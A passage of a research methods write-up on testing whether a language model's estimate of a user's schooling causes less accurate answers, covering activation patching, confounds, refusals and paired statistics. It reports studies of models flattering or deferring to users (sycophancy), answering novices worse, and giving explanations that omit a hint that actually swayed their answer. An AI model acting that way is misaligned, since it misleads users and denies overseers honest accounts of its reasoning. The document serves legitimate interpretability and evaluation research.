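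The cosine between the competence and formality directions is a good first check, since random directions barely overlap. But the effect of any overlap also depends on how strongly formality affects accuracy, so a cosine of 0.05 could be important and one of 0.3 could be harmless.

A stronger check is to remove formality from the direction, using *v*′ = *v* − (*u*·*v*)*u*, scale the result back to length one and patch again. If the gain remains, the overlap with *u* didn't produce it. If the gain disappears, the researcher has to confirm that the new patch still changes the model's revealed belief about the user's schooling, since removing formality may have removed most of the estimate too. Training the direction on one kind of cue and testing it on another, where formality doesn't vary, also helps.

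Researchers should also measure the other properties before and after the patch. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025), for example, steers the feature for one concept and records how much the outputs of probes for all the other concepts change. Probing only the target property is not enough. In an experiment in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026), success measured by the probe was perfect however closely the concept was tied to the rest of the content. But the error on a stricter measure, which also tested whether the rest had stayed the same, grew from 0.011 to 0.206 as the tie became closer.

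A change in another property doesn't always count against the explanation that the estimate causes worse answers. If the model writes a shorter answer because it takes the user for a novice, and the shortness leads to a mistake, the estimate still caused the mistake. To distinguish this from overlap, where the patched direction also carries length, the researcher can remove the length component from the patch at the layer where it is applied. If the length component still changes in later layers, the model is probably deriving it from the estimate.

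### Formality and writing style

Role-played graduates write more formally than role-played school leavers, so a direction trained on their conversations probably also includes formality. Textbooks and encyclopedias contain fewer mistakes than casual chat, and a model trained on both may answer more accurately when it writes in a formal register. A patch along this direction could then improve answers even if the model didn't use its estimate of the user. Shan and Mueller suspected a related problem in Gemma-2-9B, where features for formal language seemed to stand in for competence.

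The researcher can use the crossed prompts described earlier to check whether the direction also carries formality. The researcher trains the direction on pairs of prompts that differ only in "a doctorate" and "no training", which are equally formal, then reads it on prompts where formality and education disagree. Examples are a professor's hasty, lowercase message and a school pupil's carefully worded one. The reading should depend on the writer's education rather than the message's formality.

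The opposite test is to patch formality alone. An encyclopedia entry and a forum post on the same subject differ in formality, but neither has a user, so the difference between their activations gives a formality direction that depends little on any estimate of a user's competence. If patching along it recovers the same 5 points, the education patch result doesn't establish that the estimate affects the answers.

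Cho and colleagues ran a style check on their correctness probe. They phrased each answer in five ways, such as adding "Simply put" at the start, and found that activations varied 17 times as much between right and wrong answers as between phrasings of the same answer. The check is weak because the phrasings add only a few words. Adapting it to education would require writing the same self-description in casual, neutral and formal versions.

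### Question difficulty and topic

At least in conversations generated by a chatbot, users with more schooling also ask harder questions. If the education direction also represents question difficulty, the patch may lead the model to process the same question as if it were easier or harder.

Models represent how difficult a problem is. Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, trained probes on 60 models to predict the difficulty of math and coding problems from activations at the end of the prompt. The best probe's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.88 with difficulty ratings for contest math, which were based on how often people succeeded. For grade-school math, with ratings based on how often language models succeeded, the best correlation was 0.58.

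They then steered a small math model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, along this direction while it solved 500 problems. Steering toward "easy" raised accuracy on problems of every difficulty, and steering toward "hard" mostly lowered it on medium and hard problems. Much of the gain from steering toward "easy" may come from the model finishing answers it otherwise wouldn't have. They report that this steering shortened the output on most questions. In the example they print, the unsteered model repeated one meaningless word until it reached the length limit, but when steered toward "easy" it wrote a short solution with the correct answer, 64.

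To check whether the education patch also changes apparent question difficulty, a researcher can build a difficulty direction from questions that people have rated for difficulty, with no biography in the prompt. Measuring activations along this direction when the same question follows each biography shows whether the biography changes the question's apparent difficulty. The researcher can then remove the difficulty component from the education direction and repeat the patch.

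*Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) studied how difficulty relates to the path a model's activations take while it reasons. The researchers used iterative nullspace projection to remove difficulty information until a linear probe could explain less than 2 percent of the variation in difficulty. The relation stayed intact, so linearly readable difficulty wasn't producing it. An education effect that survived the same treatment would be hard to attribute to difficulty, unless the model stores difficulty in a form that linear probes miss.

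Topic needs a different fix because no single direction represents it. The researcher can subtract each topic's average activations before comparing educated and less educated users, so that only differences within a topic remain. They can then check whether this removed enough topic information by training the probe on conversations about cooking and testing it on conversations about travel.

### Willingness to defer to the user

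The Llama experiment with users who object showed that an education direction can strongly change how readily a model gives in. Deference can also affect first answers, because many questions imply the answer the user expects. For example, a user who asks why people use only a tenth of their brains has already stated a misconception, which the model might accept when patched toward "educated" and correct when patched toward "uneducated".

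Trivia questions that Cheng, Sieh and colleagues used in 2026 suggest a way to test whether the education patch works through deference. Each question has four versions: the question alone, the question with "I think it's" and the correct answer, the same with an incorrect answer, and the question with "I don't think it's" and the correct answer. If the patch works through deference, it should raise accuracy when the user's suggestion is right, lower it when the suggestion is wrong, and have little effect on accuracy for the plain question. If a higher estimate makes answers better in general, accuracy on the plain question should improve as well.

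### How one study tied an assumption to a behaviour

Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, suggest that chatbots agree with users too readily because they assume users want reassurance when those users want information. The study doesn't measure education, but its sequence of steps is a good model for the competence test.

1. They asked models to score the user from 0 to 1 on nine assumptions, including whether the user is seeking validation, whether the user is right, and whether the user has more information about the situation than the model.
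2. They compared the scores with the replies. Replies gave more emotional validation when the model had scored the user high on seeking emotional support (a correlation of 0.62).
3. They trained probes on two Llama models to predict these scores. The labels therefore described what a model assumed about the user, not what the user had said in a survey.
4. They added a sentence such as "Assume the user is seeking emotional support" to 300 prompts, and in another version "is not seeking". The readings moved as expected for all but two of the 63 probes. A probe that only detected the phrase "emotional support" would have scored both versions alike.
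5. They trained probes on one dataset and tested them on the others, where the results were only slightly worse.
6. They steered along the probes' directions at eight strengths, four in each direction, and measured three kinds of sycophancy.

Steering toward the assumptions they expected to cause sycophancy steadily increased emotional validation and hedging across steering strengths. Steering with probes trained directly on sycophancy reduced it about as much as steering the assumptions did, but cut a general quality score by more than half in the worst case, compared with about 10 percent at most for the assumptions. They take this as a sign that the assumptions are a mediating factor.

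That inference is reasonable but incomplete, because the researchers chose how far to steer, as Chen and colleagues did in their mediation analysis. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, steering toward "the user is seeking objectivity" made replies less direct, which shows that a direction's name is only a guess about what it does.

The effects on factual questions were weak and noisy, with one exception. When Cheng and colleagues strengthened Llama-70B's assumption that the user has more information than the model, which is the assumption closest to a competence estimate, its accuracy on plain trivia questions fell. This agrees with the Llama experiment on objections. However, they scored the answers by matching text patterns, which they list as a possible source of error.

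For competence, the first step would be to ask the model how much the user knows about the subject of the question. This should happen in a separate run, because asking a model for its assumptions sometimes made its next reply more sycophantic. The fourth step would use "Assume the user has training in biology" and "Assume the user has no training in biology". Patching, with accuracy as the measured outcome, would replace the last step.

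### Intended length and simplicity

A model that estimates that its user is a novice may write a shorter or simpler answer. When it solves a problem step by step, a shorter answer can leave out steps it needed. The same thing could happen without any estimate of the user's competence if the education direction overlaps with a direction for answer length.

*On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that models which reason before answering set the length of that reasoning along linear directions, after processing the question but before writing anything. *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025) found that steering attention heads related to difficulty changed output length by a different amount than random controls did. So an education direction that carries difficulty may also carry length.

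The most direct check is to hold answer length fixed. If the model may reply only with the letter of an answer option, the patch can't change how much it writes, so length can't explain any remaining gain. The researcher can also build a length direction from pairs of prompts that ask for a brief or a detailed answer, and remove that direction before patching. Simplicity needs the same check, using pairs of prompts that ask for plain or technical language.

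### The model's own chance of being correct

Patching the direction would look most like mediation if the direction also encoded whether the model is about to answer correctly. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) looked for such a signal in six open models. They recorded activations at the last token of each question, before the model wrote anything, and subtracted the average for questions it went on to miss from the average for questions it got right. The direction they built from trivia questions also predicted success on questions about cities, birth years and Olympic medals, but not on grade-school math. Questions that a model answered with "I don't know" usually scored low on this direction, so it seems to capture confidence too.

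A signal for whether the model will answer correctly can enter the education direction through the accuracy gap between the two groups of users. Suppose Llama gets 89 percent of the questions right after biographies of educated users and 75 percent after the others, and let Δ be the difference between its average activations for questions it will get right and questions it will miss. The difference in average activations between the two groups on those questions then includes 0.14Δ, regardless of how the model represents the users. Patching along that difference pushes the model toward its activations for questions it will get right, which could improve its answers.

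To prevent this, the researcher can compute the direction only from questions that the model answers correctly after both biographies, so that both groups contain only correct answers. The researcher can also train the direction on messages that contain no test question.

Comparing the education direction with one correctness direction gives limited evidence, because there are several correctness directions. Cho and colleagues found one in TruthfulQA and another in HaluEval, a set of examples of false answers. Each worked well on its own dataset, but the absolute cosine between them was 0.08. A low cosine between the education direction and one of them is therefore weak evidence about its cosine with the other. The correctness direction should come from the same kind of questions as the test.

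The direction for answer correctness should be derived from the model's own answers. On multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, Cho and colleagues' detector had an AUROC of 0.957 on answers they supplied and 0.688 on answers that Qwen2-7B wrote itself. AUROC is the chance that a detector ranks a random correct answer above a random incorrect one, so 0.5 is guessing. For GPT-OSS-20B, a model that reasons at length, *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.64 for a linear probe and 0.76 for a nonlinear one at high reasoning effort, so deleting a single direction would leave part of the signal behind.

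### Whether correctness directions improve answers

This overlap could distort the competence test if steering along a correctness direction changes accuracy. The evidence from 2026 on whether it does is mixed.

Cho and colleagues repeated their TruthfulQA experiment on six models, using 617 questions for each. The table shows how many percentage points the rate of wrong answers fell between the strongest push away from "correct" and the strongest push toward it.

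| Model | Correctness direction | Random direction | Orthogonal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 9.1 | −0.8 | −0.3 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 9.1 | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10.0 | 2.1 | 3.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.3 | −1.9 | −1.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.4 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.8 | −3.1 | −4.5 |

All six models improved along the learned direction, which is fairly strong evidence of a real effect. But these figures measure the change from one end of the range of steering strengths to the other. Qwen2-7B's rate of wrong answers was 61 percent at one end, 56 percent without steering and 52 percent at the other end, so steering improved the normal model by only 4 points. In Gemma, the orthogonal control changed the rate more than the learned direction did, though it moved the rate the opposite way. Treating the two ends of the range as separate samples gives a margin of error of about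 5.5 points, so the result for any of the last three models could be chance.

*On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues, October 2026) reports no dependable improvement. The researchers trained a 3-million-parameter model from scratch on one puzzle, combining six numbers to reach a target. The model writes out its search and can go back from dead ends. By the end of a solution, a linear probe could tell whether the answer would be correct with an AUROC of about 0.94.

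They built correctness directions in three ways, including training one directly to make correct final answers more likely, and steered the model on 256 problems. In the best settings they show, a difference of averages corrected 5 answers and spoiled 4, and the directly trained direction corrected 5 and spoiled 3. Steering all 22 attention heads along the probes' weights corrected 3 and spoiled 7. Steering at more points in the solution changed more answers, mainly for the worse. The model is tiny and knows only one puzzle, so the result may not apply to a chatbot, but it is a clear case of a property that a probe reads easily and that steering doesn't improve.

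*COMPASS* (Dutta, Thopalli and Narayanaswamy, 2026), from the same month, reported large gains from steering only eight attention heads. It also took its direction from the difference between average activations for right and wrong answers. The researchers chose the heads where a push along this direction would most favour the words that usually begin a correct reply. On grade-school math problems, accuracy rose from 66.8 to 83.7 percent for Llama-3.1-8B, from 76.2 to 89.8 for Qwen3-4B and from 49.4 to 88.0 for Gemma 4 12B.

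Steering the heads where a probe could best detect correctness lowered Llama's score on a harder set of math problems from 42.4 to 23.6 percent. Steering eight random heads from the same layers left its score almost unchanged, and steering the chosen heads in a random direction lowered it slightly.

The two October results are compatible because the unsteered models differed in how much working they wrote. Dutta and colleagues had told their models to give the answer without working. Correct replies often began with "To" and incorrect ones with a dollar sign, and the steered models opened with "To" and wrote a short derivation. Steering seems to have restored the working that the prompt had discouraged. The puzzle model already wrote out every step, so steering could not help it in the same way.

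An education patch could do the same thing. If it makes the model show its working to a user it represents as a graduate, accuracy will rise on any task where working helps. A researcher can check for this by counting the patched replies that include steps missing from the unpatched ones.

### Separating refusals from wrong answers

Accuracy scoring usually counts each answer as either correct or not correct. The second category includes false answers, refusals, replies of "I don't know", replies that the scoring program can't read, and sometimes simple answers that are true but don't match the reference. A patch can change how often any of the others occur without changing how often the model states something false.

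The invented counts below are for 1,000 questions. The patch inserts the educated user's component into the low-cue prompt.

| Outcome | High-cue prompt | Low-cue prompt | Low-cue prompt, patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 784 | 720 | 768 |
| Wrong | 196 | 180 | 192 |
| Refused | 0 | 80 | 20 |
| Unreadable | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Accuracy on all questions | 78.4% | 72.0% | 76.8% |
| Accuracy on answered questions | 80.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% |

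The patch only makes the model refuse less often. In every column, the model is right on 80 percent of the questions it answers. With the patch, it answers 60 questions it had refused, 12 of them wrongly, and this raises the usual accuracy figure by 4.8 points, three-quarters of the 6.4-point gap. This result would be good evidence that the estimate causes refusals, which also harm users, but no evidence that it makes the model's answers less accurate.

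Accuracy on answered questions can also mislead. If the model refuses mostly hard questions, a patch that reduces refusals adds hard questions to the answered set, and accuracy falls even if no other answer changes. Comparing each question's outcome with and without the patch avoids this. In this example, 48 questions went from refused to correct, 12 went from refused to wrong, and none went from wrong to correct.

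"I don't know" replies should have a separate row, because the correctness direction that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found also predicts them. A patch that makes the model more confident may turn those replies into guesses. On a four-option test, replacing 60 of them with blind guesses would add about 15 correct answers and 45 wrong ones.

### Multiple choice, free text and visible reasoning

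A program can score a multiple-choice letter exactly. The format also fixes the length of the answer and leaves no room for simplification, which rules out two of the rival explanations. However, a model can guess the right letter by luck, which is why Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used only open questions. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) describes multiple-choice answering as two stages, in which the model first chooses the content of an answer and then attaches a letter to it. The patch may disrupt the second stage, causing a model that had picked the right answer to give the wrong letter. Asking for the text of the chosen option would reveal this.

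Free text is closer to what chatbot users receive, but someone has to judge it, and the judgment can depend on wording that the patch changes. Cho and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it shared more words with the correct reference answers than with the incorrect ones. If the correct reference is "erythrocytes" and the model tells an apparent novice "the red ones", the answer is right but shares no words with the reference, so lowering the estimate would seem to cause an error. Cho and colleagues scored 300 free-text answers both this way and with Qwen2-7B as the judge. The two methods agreed poorly, and the researchers left free-text evaluation for later work.

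Dutta and colleagues take useful precautions when grading math answers. They first compare each final answer with the reference by fixed rules, since a program that takes the last number would read 109/33 as 33. If the rules mark an answer wrong, an unsteered copy of the model restates the final answer in a standard form, and the same rules check it again. They grade every method this way. The second check can only change a grade from wrong to right, so it may overstate accuracy slightly. For the competence test, the judge should also not know which user the answer was for or whether the researcher had patched the model, and people should check a sample of the grades.

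The patch's effect is easier to interpret when the model must answer at once, because the patch then acts on a single short computation. If the model can write out its reasoning first, it may correct a mistake caused by a low estimate, or it may write less for an apparent novice and miss a step. Running both versions shows which happens. An effect that appears only with visible reasoning probably comes from how much the model writes, while one that appears only in immediate answers suggests that the model can make up for a low estimate by working through the problem.

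Longer answers are also more likely to hit the length limit, and a reply cut off before its conclusion usually counts as wrong. The small math model that repeated a single word until the limit is an extreme case. The researcher should report how many replies hit the limit in each condition, and repeat the test with a higher limit if the counts differ.

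## From measurements to a verdict

The test produces four accuracies. In the earlier invented example, the model scored 80 percent on the high-cue prompt, 72 on the low-cue prompt, 75 on the low-cue prompt with the high estimate patched in, and 78 on the high-cue prompt with the low estimate patched in. If each figure comes from the same 1,000 questions, patching in the high estimate appears to add 30 correct answers. But chance affects all four figures, and a model that answers 720 of these questions correctly might easily have answered 735 of another 1,000, a difference half as large as that gain.

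### Counting repaired and broken answers

Because every condition uses the same questions, the researcher can compare the answers one question at a time. A patch *repairs* a question if the model gets it wrong without the patch and right with it, and *breaks* a question if the opposite happens. These invented counts would produce the four accuracies:

| Change | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Net effect in points | 95% interval |
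|---|---|---|---|---|
| From high-cue to low-cue prompt | 30 | 110 | 8 lost | 5.7 to 10.3 |
| High estimate patched into low-cue prompt | 60 | 30 | 3 gained | 1.1 to 4.9 |
| Low estimate patched into high-cue prompt | 30 | 50 | 2 lost | 0.3 to 3.7 |

If a share *c* of the *n* answers changes and the net change is *d*, the standard error is

√((*c* − *d*²) / *n*)

For the 3-point gain, *c* is 0.09 and *d* is 0.03, which gives a standard error of 0.94 points. The interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way. Treating 72 and 75 percent as scores from two unrelated sets of questions would give an interval from −0.9 to 6.9, which includes zero. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends comparing scores question by question whenever both sets come from the same questions.

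*McNemar's test* uses only the questions whose outcome changed. If the patch were equally likely to turn a right answer wrong or a wrong answer right, a split at least as uneven as 60 to 30 would occur about 0.2 percent of the time.

Counting the correct answers that a patch breaks also shows what kind of change the patch makes. Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, studied math solutions in which a model wrote a minus where a plus belonged. Subtracting one direction from the activations of Llama-3.3-70B corrected 13 of 14 such errors in integration problems. The same edit also made correct minus signs wrong, but it changed none of the 72 correct plus signs. So the edit made the model write "plus" more often rather than making it better at choosing the sign.

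In the example above, the patch recovers 3 points in one direction and loses 2 in the other. That 1-point difference is uncertain by roughly 2.5 points each way, so 1,000 questions can't establish whether the two effects differ. A difference that persisted in a larger test would mean that the estimate does more harm with one kind of prompt. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that the effect measured by patching one component generally includes such interactions with the rest of the model.

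### Resampling whole questions

For a more complicated figure, such as the share of the gap that a patch closes, researchers usually get an interval from the *bootstrap*. They draw 1,000 questions at random from the 1,000 in the test, putting each one back before the next draw, so some appear more than once and others not at all. They keep each question's four answers together. They then recompute the figure, repeat the process at least a thousand times, and report the range that contains the middle 95 percent of the results. Miller considers this unnecessary for a plain average, where the formula works well.

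The researcher must resample whole questions, because answers to the same question are not independent. A test that puts ten biographies before each of 100 questions produces 1,000 answers, but if the model can't answer a question about enzymes, it will probably get it wrong all ten times. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples questions instead of paraphrases for this reason. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the one calculated without accounting for this grouping.

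Resampling questions doesn't capture the uncertainty from the choice of biographies. With only Jimmy and Dr. Williams, even a million questions would give a precise estimate for only those two paragraphs. Claude 3 Opus had a SciQ gap of 2.4 points for one matched pair of biographies and 25.5 for another, so a third pair could give a very different result. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) reports simulations in which intervals that ignored the choice of prompt became less trustworthy as the number of questions grew, because the error from that choice didn't shrink.

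The remedy is to use many biographies and include them in the analysis. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, fits one model to all the conditions at once and treats the questions as a random sample. With two conditions, this gives the same result as Miller's paired method. A researcher could treat the biographies as a random sample too.

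### The share of a small gap

In the example, the patch closes 3 points of the 8-point gap, or 37.5 percent, and that ratio is meaningful because the gap is clearly larger than zero. Suppose instead that the gap is 2 points, with an interval from −0.1 to 4.1, and that the patch recovers 1 point. The estimated share is 50 percent, but it would be 25 percent if the true gap were 4 points, 500 percent if it were 0.2 points, and negative if the gap were slightly below zero.

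The ratio of the indirect effect to the total effect is least reliable when the direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. In *Quantifying Inconsistent Mediation*, Sium, Shafee and colleagues (2026) simulated 10,000 datasets with a direct effect of 0.40 and an indirect effect of −0.38. The true ratio is −19, but the estimates ranged from about −13,800 to 24,300. A chatbot equivalent would be wording that directly lowers the score by 4 points while the model's low estimate of the user's competence raises it by 3.8, leaving a gap of 0.2.

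They propose dividing the size of the indirect effect by the combined sizes of the direct and indirect effects, ignoring their signs. Here that gives 3.8/7.8, or 49 percent, and the result always falls between 0 and 100 percent. But if neither route had any effect and the two estimates were equally noisy, this measure would still average about 50 percent.

The safest course is to report each effect in points with its interval, and to add the share only when the gap's own interval excludes zero. *Comparative Causal Mediation and Relaxing the Assumption of No Mediator-Outcome Confounding* (2016) reports that standard methods give roughly correct intervals for a ratio in that case. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) instead discards bootstrap draws in which the difference is below 0.01, so its intervals look tidier but describe only the draws in which the effect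 was not close to zero.

### How many questions the test needs

A study's *power* is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size. The usual aim is an 80 percent chance at the 5 percent significance level, which requires

*n* = 7.84 × (*c* − *d*²) / *d*²

questions, where 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)². Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, recommends this formula, which is decades old, for comparing models on shared questions. Miller's more general version gives the same answer when each question has one fixed score per condition.

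| Repaired | Broken | Net gain in points | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 3% | 3 | about 780 |
| 4% | 1% | 3 | about 430 |
| 5% | 4% | 1 | about 7,050 |
| 2% | 1% | 1 | about 2,350 |

TruthfulQA's 817 questions are therefore just enough to detect a net gain of 3 points when the patch changes 9 percent of the answers. Detecting a net gain of 1 point at the same rate of change takes about nine times as many questions. Detecting the same gain takes fewer questions if the patch changes fewer answers, which is another reason to replace only one component of the activations.

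The most important comparison is between the competence patch and a control patch. The same formula applies, with *c* as the share of questions on which the two patches give different results. Researchers should avoid using a sample-size calculator for unrelated samples and then adjusting for the pairing. In one case from Kotawala, this shortcut gives 515 questions when the correct number is 1,028.

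When the model's answers vary, asking each question several times also makes smaller differences detectable. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten cuts the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. For multiple-choice questions answered immediately, the researcher can instead score the probability that the model assigns to the correct letter, which removes this source of noise.

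The number of questions also limits what a null result can rule out. If a patch changes 9 percent of 1,000 answers and fixes as many as it breaks, the interval runs from −1.9 to +1.9 points. That would rule out the estimate causing more than about a quarter of an 8-point gap, but not three-quarters of a 2.4-point gap, like Claude's for the American pair.

Running more questions until the result becomes significant invalidates these calculations, because a noisy result will often cross the threshold briefly. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) provides intervals for patching effects that stay valid however often the researcher checks the results.

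### Choosing the patch on separate questions

A researcher might try the patch at all 32 layers of Llama 3-8B. Suppose the patch has no real effect on accuracy at any layer but changes 9 percent of the answers at random. On 1,000 questions, its measured effect at each layer would then have a standard deviation of about 0.95 points, and the best of 32 independent results would show a gain of about 2 points. Neighbouring layers give similar results, which would make this chance gain somewhat smaller, but trying several directions and strengths would increase it again.

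Statisticians call using the same data to choose and test a hypothesis *double dipping*. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) measured a version of it across 2,047 datasets by picking the model configuration with the best test score. The scores were consistently inflated when there were five or more configurations to pick from, but not when there were one or two.

The choice of direction is as vulnerable to overfitting as the choice of layer. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, looked for a direction that predicts when a model will abandon a correct answer under pressure. Their direction had an AUROC of 0.81 in a pilot with 13 questions, but only 0.53, about the same as guessing, on questions they hadn't used to build it. The same procedure scored 1.0 on a direction known to exist, which marked whether the user had pushed back, so the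 method itself wasn't at fault.

*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) divides the questions into three sets. The researcher builds the direction on the first, chooses the layer and other settings on the second, and runs the final test once on the third. The paper also rules out choosing the layer by where the intervention works, which is another reason to choose it by the revealed belief rather than by accuracy.

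Agarwal and colleagues recorded their predictions and pass marks before they looked at the held-out data. Of 29 checks, 23 passed, and they reported the six failures. A competence study could also record in advance the smallest gain that would count, the largest change allowed in the controls, and which comparison is the main one.

Eftekharizadeh's experiments also suggest using a direction built from scrambled labels as a stricter control than a random direction. The experiments tested whether a model's explanation of its answer draws on a hint that had influenced the answer. In the strongest case, a direction built to represent the hint had a clearly larger effect than a matched random direction, but a direction built by the same procedure from scrambled labels reproduced 61 to 76 percent of the hint direction's effect. For competence, the researcher would randomly reassign "educated" and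 "less educated" among the training prompts, build a new direction and patch along it. If the scrambled direction recovers 2 of the 3 points, only the remaining point can count as evidence that the estimate causes worse answers.

### Measuring the revealed belief after the patch

Before interpreting any change in accuracy, the researcher should measure the revealed belief again by running the same patch on separate conversations and asking the model follow-up questions about the user.

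Suppose the model's answers imply a college degree for 90 percent of high-cue users, 20 percent of low-cue users, and 85 percent of low-cue users after the patch. The patch has then moved the belief almost all the way to its high-cue level. If the last figure were only 30 percent, an unchanged accuracy gap would be weak evidence that the belief doesn't affect accuracy, because the answers would still imply that most low-cue users lack a degree. If accuracy improves but the belief doesn't change, the patch probably improved the answers through something else that the direction encodes.

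Follow-up answers can also mislead. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) discusses *causal bypassing*, in which an intervention makes a model give an accurate-looking report without acting through the internal state the report describes. For example, a patch might make the word "graduate" more likely without changing the estimate the model uses to answer biology questions.

In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) tested whether a model computes from its internal record of a puzzle's hidden state, which changes with each move. They edited that record but left the text unchanged. The model then applied the next move to the edited state 80 percent of the time in one version of the puzzle and 91 percent in another, compared with about 2 percent after random edits. When they changed the next move, the answer changed to match.

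The equivalent for competence is to ask questions that use the estimate in different ways, such as which textbook would suit the user, whether they could tutor a child in algebra, and what salary they might expect. A patch that changes the estimate should change all of these answers sensibly, while one that only favours certain words probably won't.

### Reading the pattern of results

The table assumes enough questions, a patch chosen on separate data and a check of the revealed belief.

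| Result | What it supports | What to test next |
|---|---|---|
| The patch closes part of the gap, the reverse patch opens it, and the controls do nothing | Something along this direction causes that part of the gap, in this model and with these prompts. The competence estimate is the leading candidate. | Remove formality, difficulty and the other overlapping properties from the direction, then repeat with a different kind of cue. |
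| Steering changes accuracy but patching doesn't | The direction can affect answers. There is no evidence that it causes the ordinary gap. | Steer by only the natural difference between the prompts, and patch at every layer from the chosen one onward. |
| The gap persists with the estimate held fixed | If the revealed belief is now the same for both groups, the remaining gap is a direct effect. If it still differs, the test has failed to fix the estimate. | Patch more layers and dimensions until the beliefs match, then measure the gap again. |
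| Both groups get worse | The intervention damages the model. A smaller gap may only mean that both groups are closer to guessing. | Use natural values instead of zeros, and compare the damage with that from matched controls. |
| Only refusals change | The estimate may affect whether the model answers. There is no evidence that it causes false answers. | Require an answer to every question and patch again. |
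| The patch works for biographies but not for faulty wording | The direction accounts for some of the effect of stated background. Faulty wording may lower accuracy directly, or the direction may miss an estimate formed from spelling and grammar. | Check whether the patch changes the revealed belief after faulty wording, and rebuild the direction from prompts that differ only in writing. |

Even the most favourable pattern of results can be overturned by the controls. In the *Causal Tongue-Tie* experiment, patching an average direction corrected 19 percent of the wrong answers, which could have been mistaken for a success, but a random control corrected 31 percent. Scrambling the layer made the model favour "yes", which happened to be the right answer to many of the questions.

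Shih and colleagues found the second pattern in two models doing language exercises. Their reference effect came from patching activations at one layer and every later one. Adding a steering vector at only the first of these layers produced 54 percent of that effect in Qwen and 82 percent in Llama, while copying the natural activation there produced less than 2 percent. The steering vectors were 77 and 26 times as long as the typical natural difference in activations between the prompts, and their effect almost disappeared when the researchers shrank them to natural size. However, patching the later layers too did have an effect, so a failed patch at one layer doesn't show that natural activations have none.

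The third pattern also needs careful interpretation. Agarwal and colleagues found that Phi-4 wrote its signs as late in the network as Llama did, yet the edit that worked on Llama changed almost nothing in Phi-4. About 15 of Phi-4's layers contributed to the sign, with a much larger margin between plus and minus. A competence patch could likewise fail because the model has many other sources for the same estimate. Eftekharizadeh therefore treats a failed intervention as "not established" for the pathway tested, not as evidence that the model doesn't use the variable.

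A researcher may also find several patterns at once, and the verdict should then report each effect separately. If the patch recovers 4 of 8 points, and 3 of those 4 come from questions the model had refused, the estimate causes about 3 of the 8 points through refusals and about 1 point through false answers. The verdict should add that 1,000 questions are too few to distinguish that 1 point from zero.

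### Models with inaccessible activations

Two of the three models that Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, are closed. Outside researchers can send prompts and read the answers, but they can't see or change the activations. This means they can't use patching, which is needed to measure the indirect effect directly.

The crossed prompts and the control sentences about the user's neighbour still work, because they require only the model's answers. If accuracy on polished questions falls when users say they are novices but not when they say their neighbour is one, it becomes more plausible that the model's estimate of the user's competence causes the worse answers. However, the model might instead be reacting to the user's statement without forming a general estimate.

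An instruction like those that Cheng and colleagues used can partly replace a patch. The researcher adds "Assume the user has training in biology" after both Jimmy's biography and Dr. Williams's, checks with follow-up questions that the model now estimates that both have this training, and measures the gap again. A smaller gap would suggest that the estimate contributes to the difference in answers, but the change would mix the indirect effect with any interaction between the estimate and the prompt. The added text can also change the answers without changing the estimate.

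Separately measuring how much a biography changes the revealed belief and how much an instructed belief changes accuracy, then multiplying the two averages, can give the wrong sign for the mediated effect. *Experiments and Causal Mechanisms* (Imai, 2022) gives a numerical example in which both links average +0.2 but the mediated effect is −0.2. This can happen when the cause changes the mediator in different cases from those in which the mediator helps. For instance, a biography might lower the estimate mainly on medical questions, while a low estimate causes errors mainly in physics.

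Asking a closed model about its assumptions gives weaker evidence. *DAIQ* (2025) prompts models to infer the gender, race and socioeconomic status of whoever wrote a neutral question. The results show what a model can infer when prompted, but it may not make those inferences when it simply answers the question.

Asking the model why it gave a worse answer isn't reliable either. Eftekharizadeh put a sentence before each question claiming that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. This raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points in three models. Yet in three of the four models tested, the explanations credited the expert's opinion in at most 1.8 percent of cases. So if a closed model doesn't mention the user's schooling, that is not evidence that schooling had no effect.

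Researchers can run the full test on an open model, but the result may not carry over to other models. When Aamir and Bin Adil challenged correct answers, asking "Are you sure?" misled the small Qwen model more often than an emotional appeal did, but the appeal misled the small Llama model more often. Llama 3-8B and Claude 3 Opus also differ in which biographies lower their accuracy, so if a patch closed Llama's gap, it would only be a hypothesis that the same patch would close Claude's. To test that, Anthropic would have to run the patch on Claude or give other researchers access to its activations.
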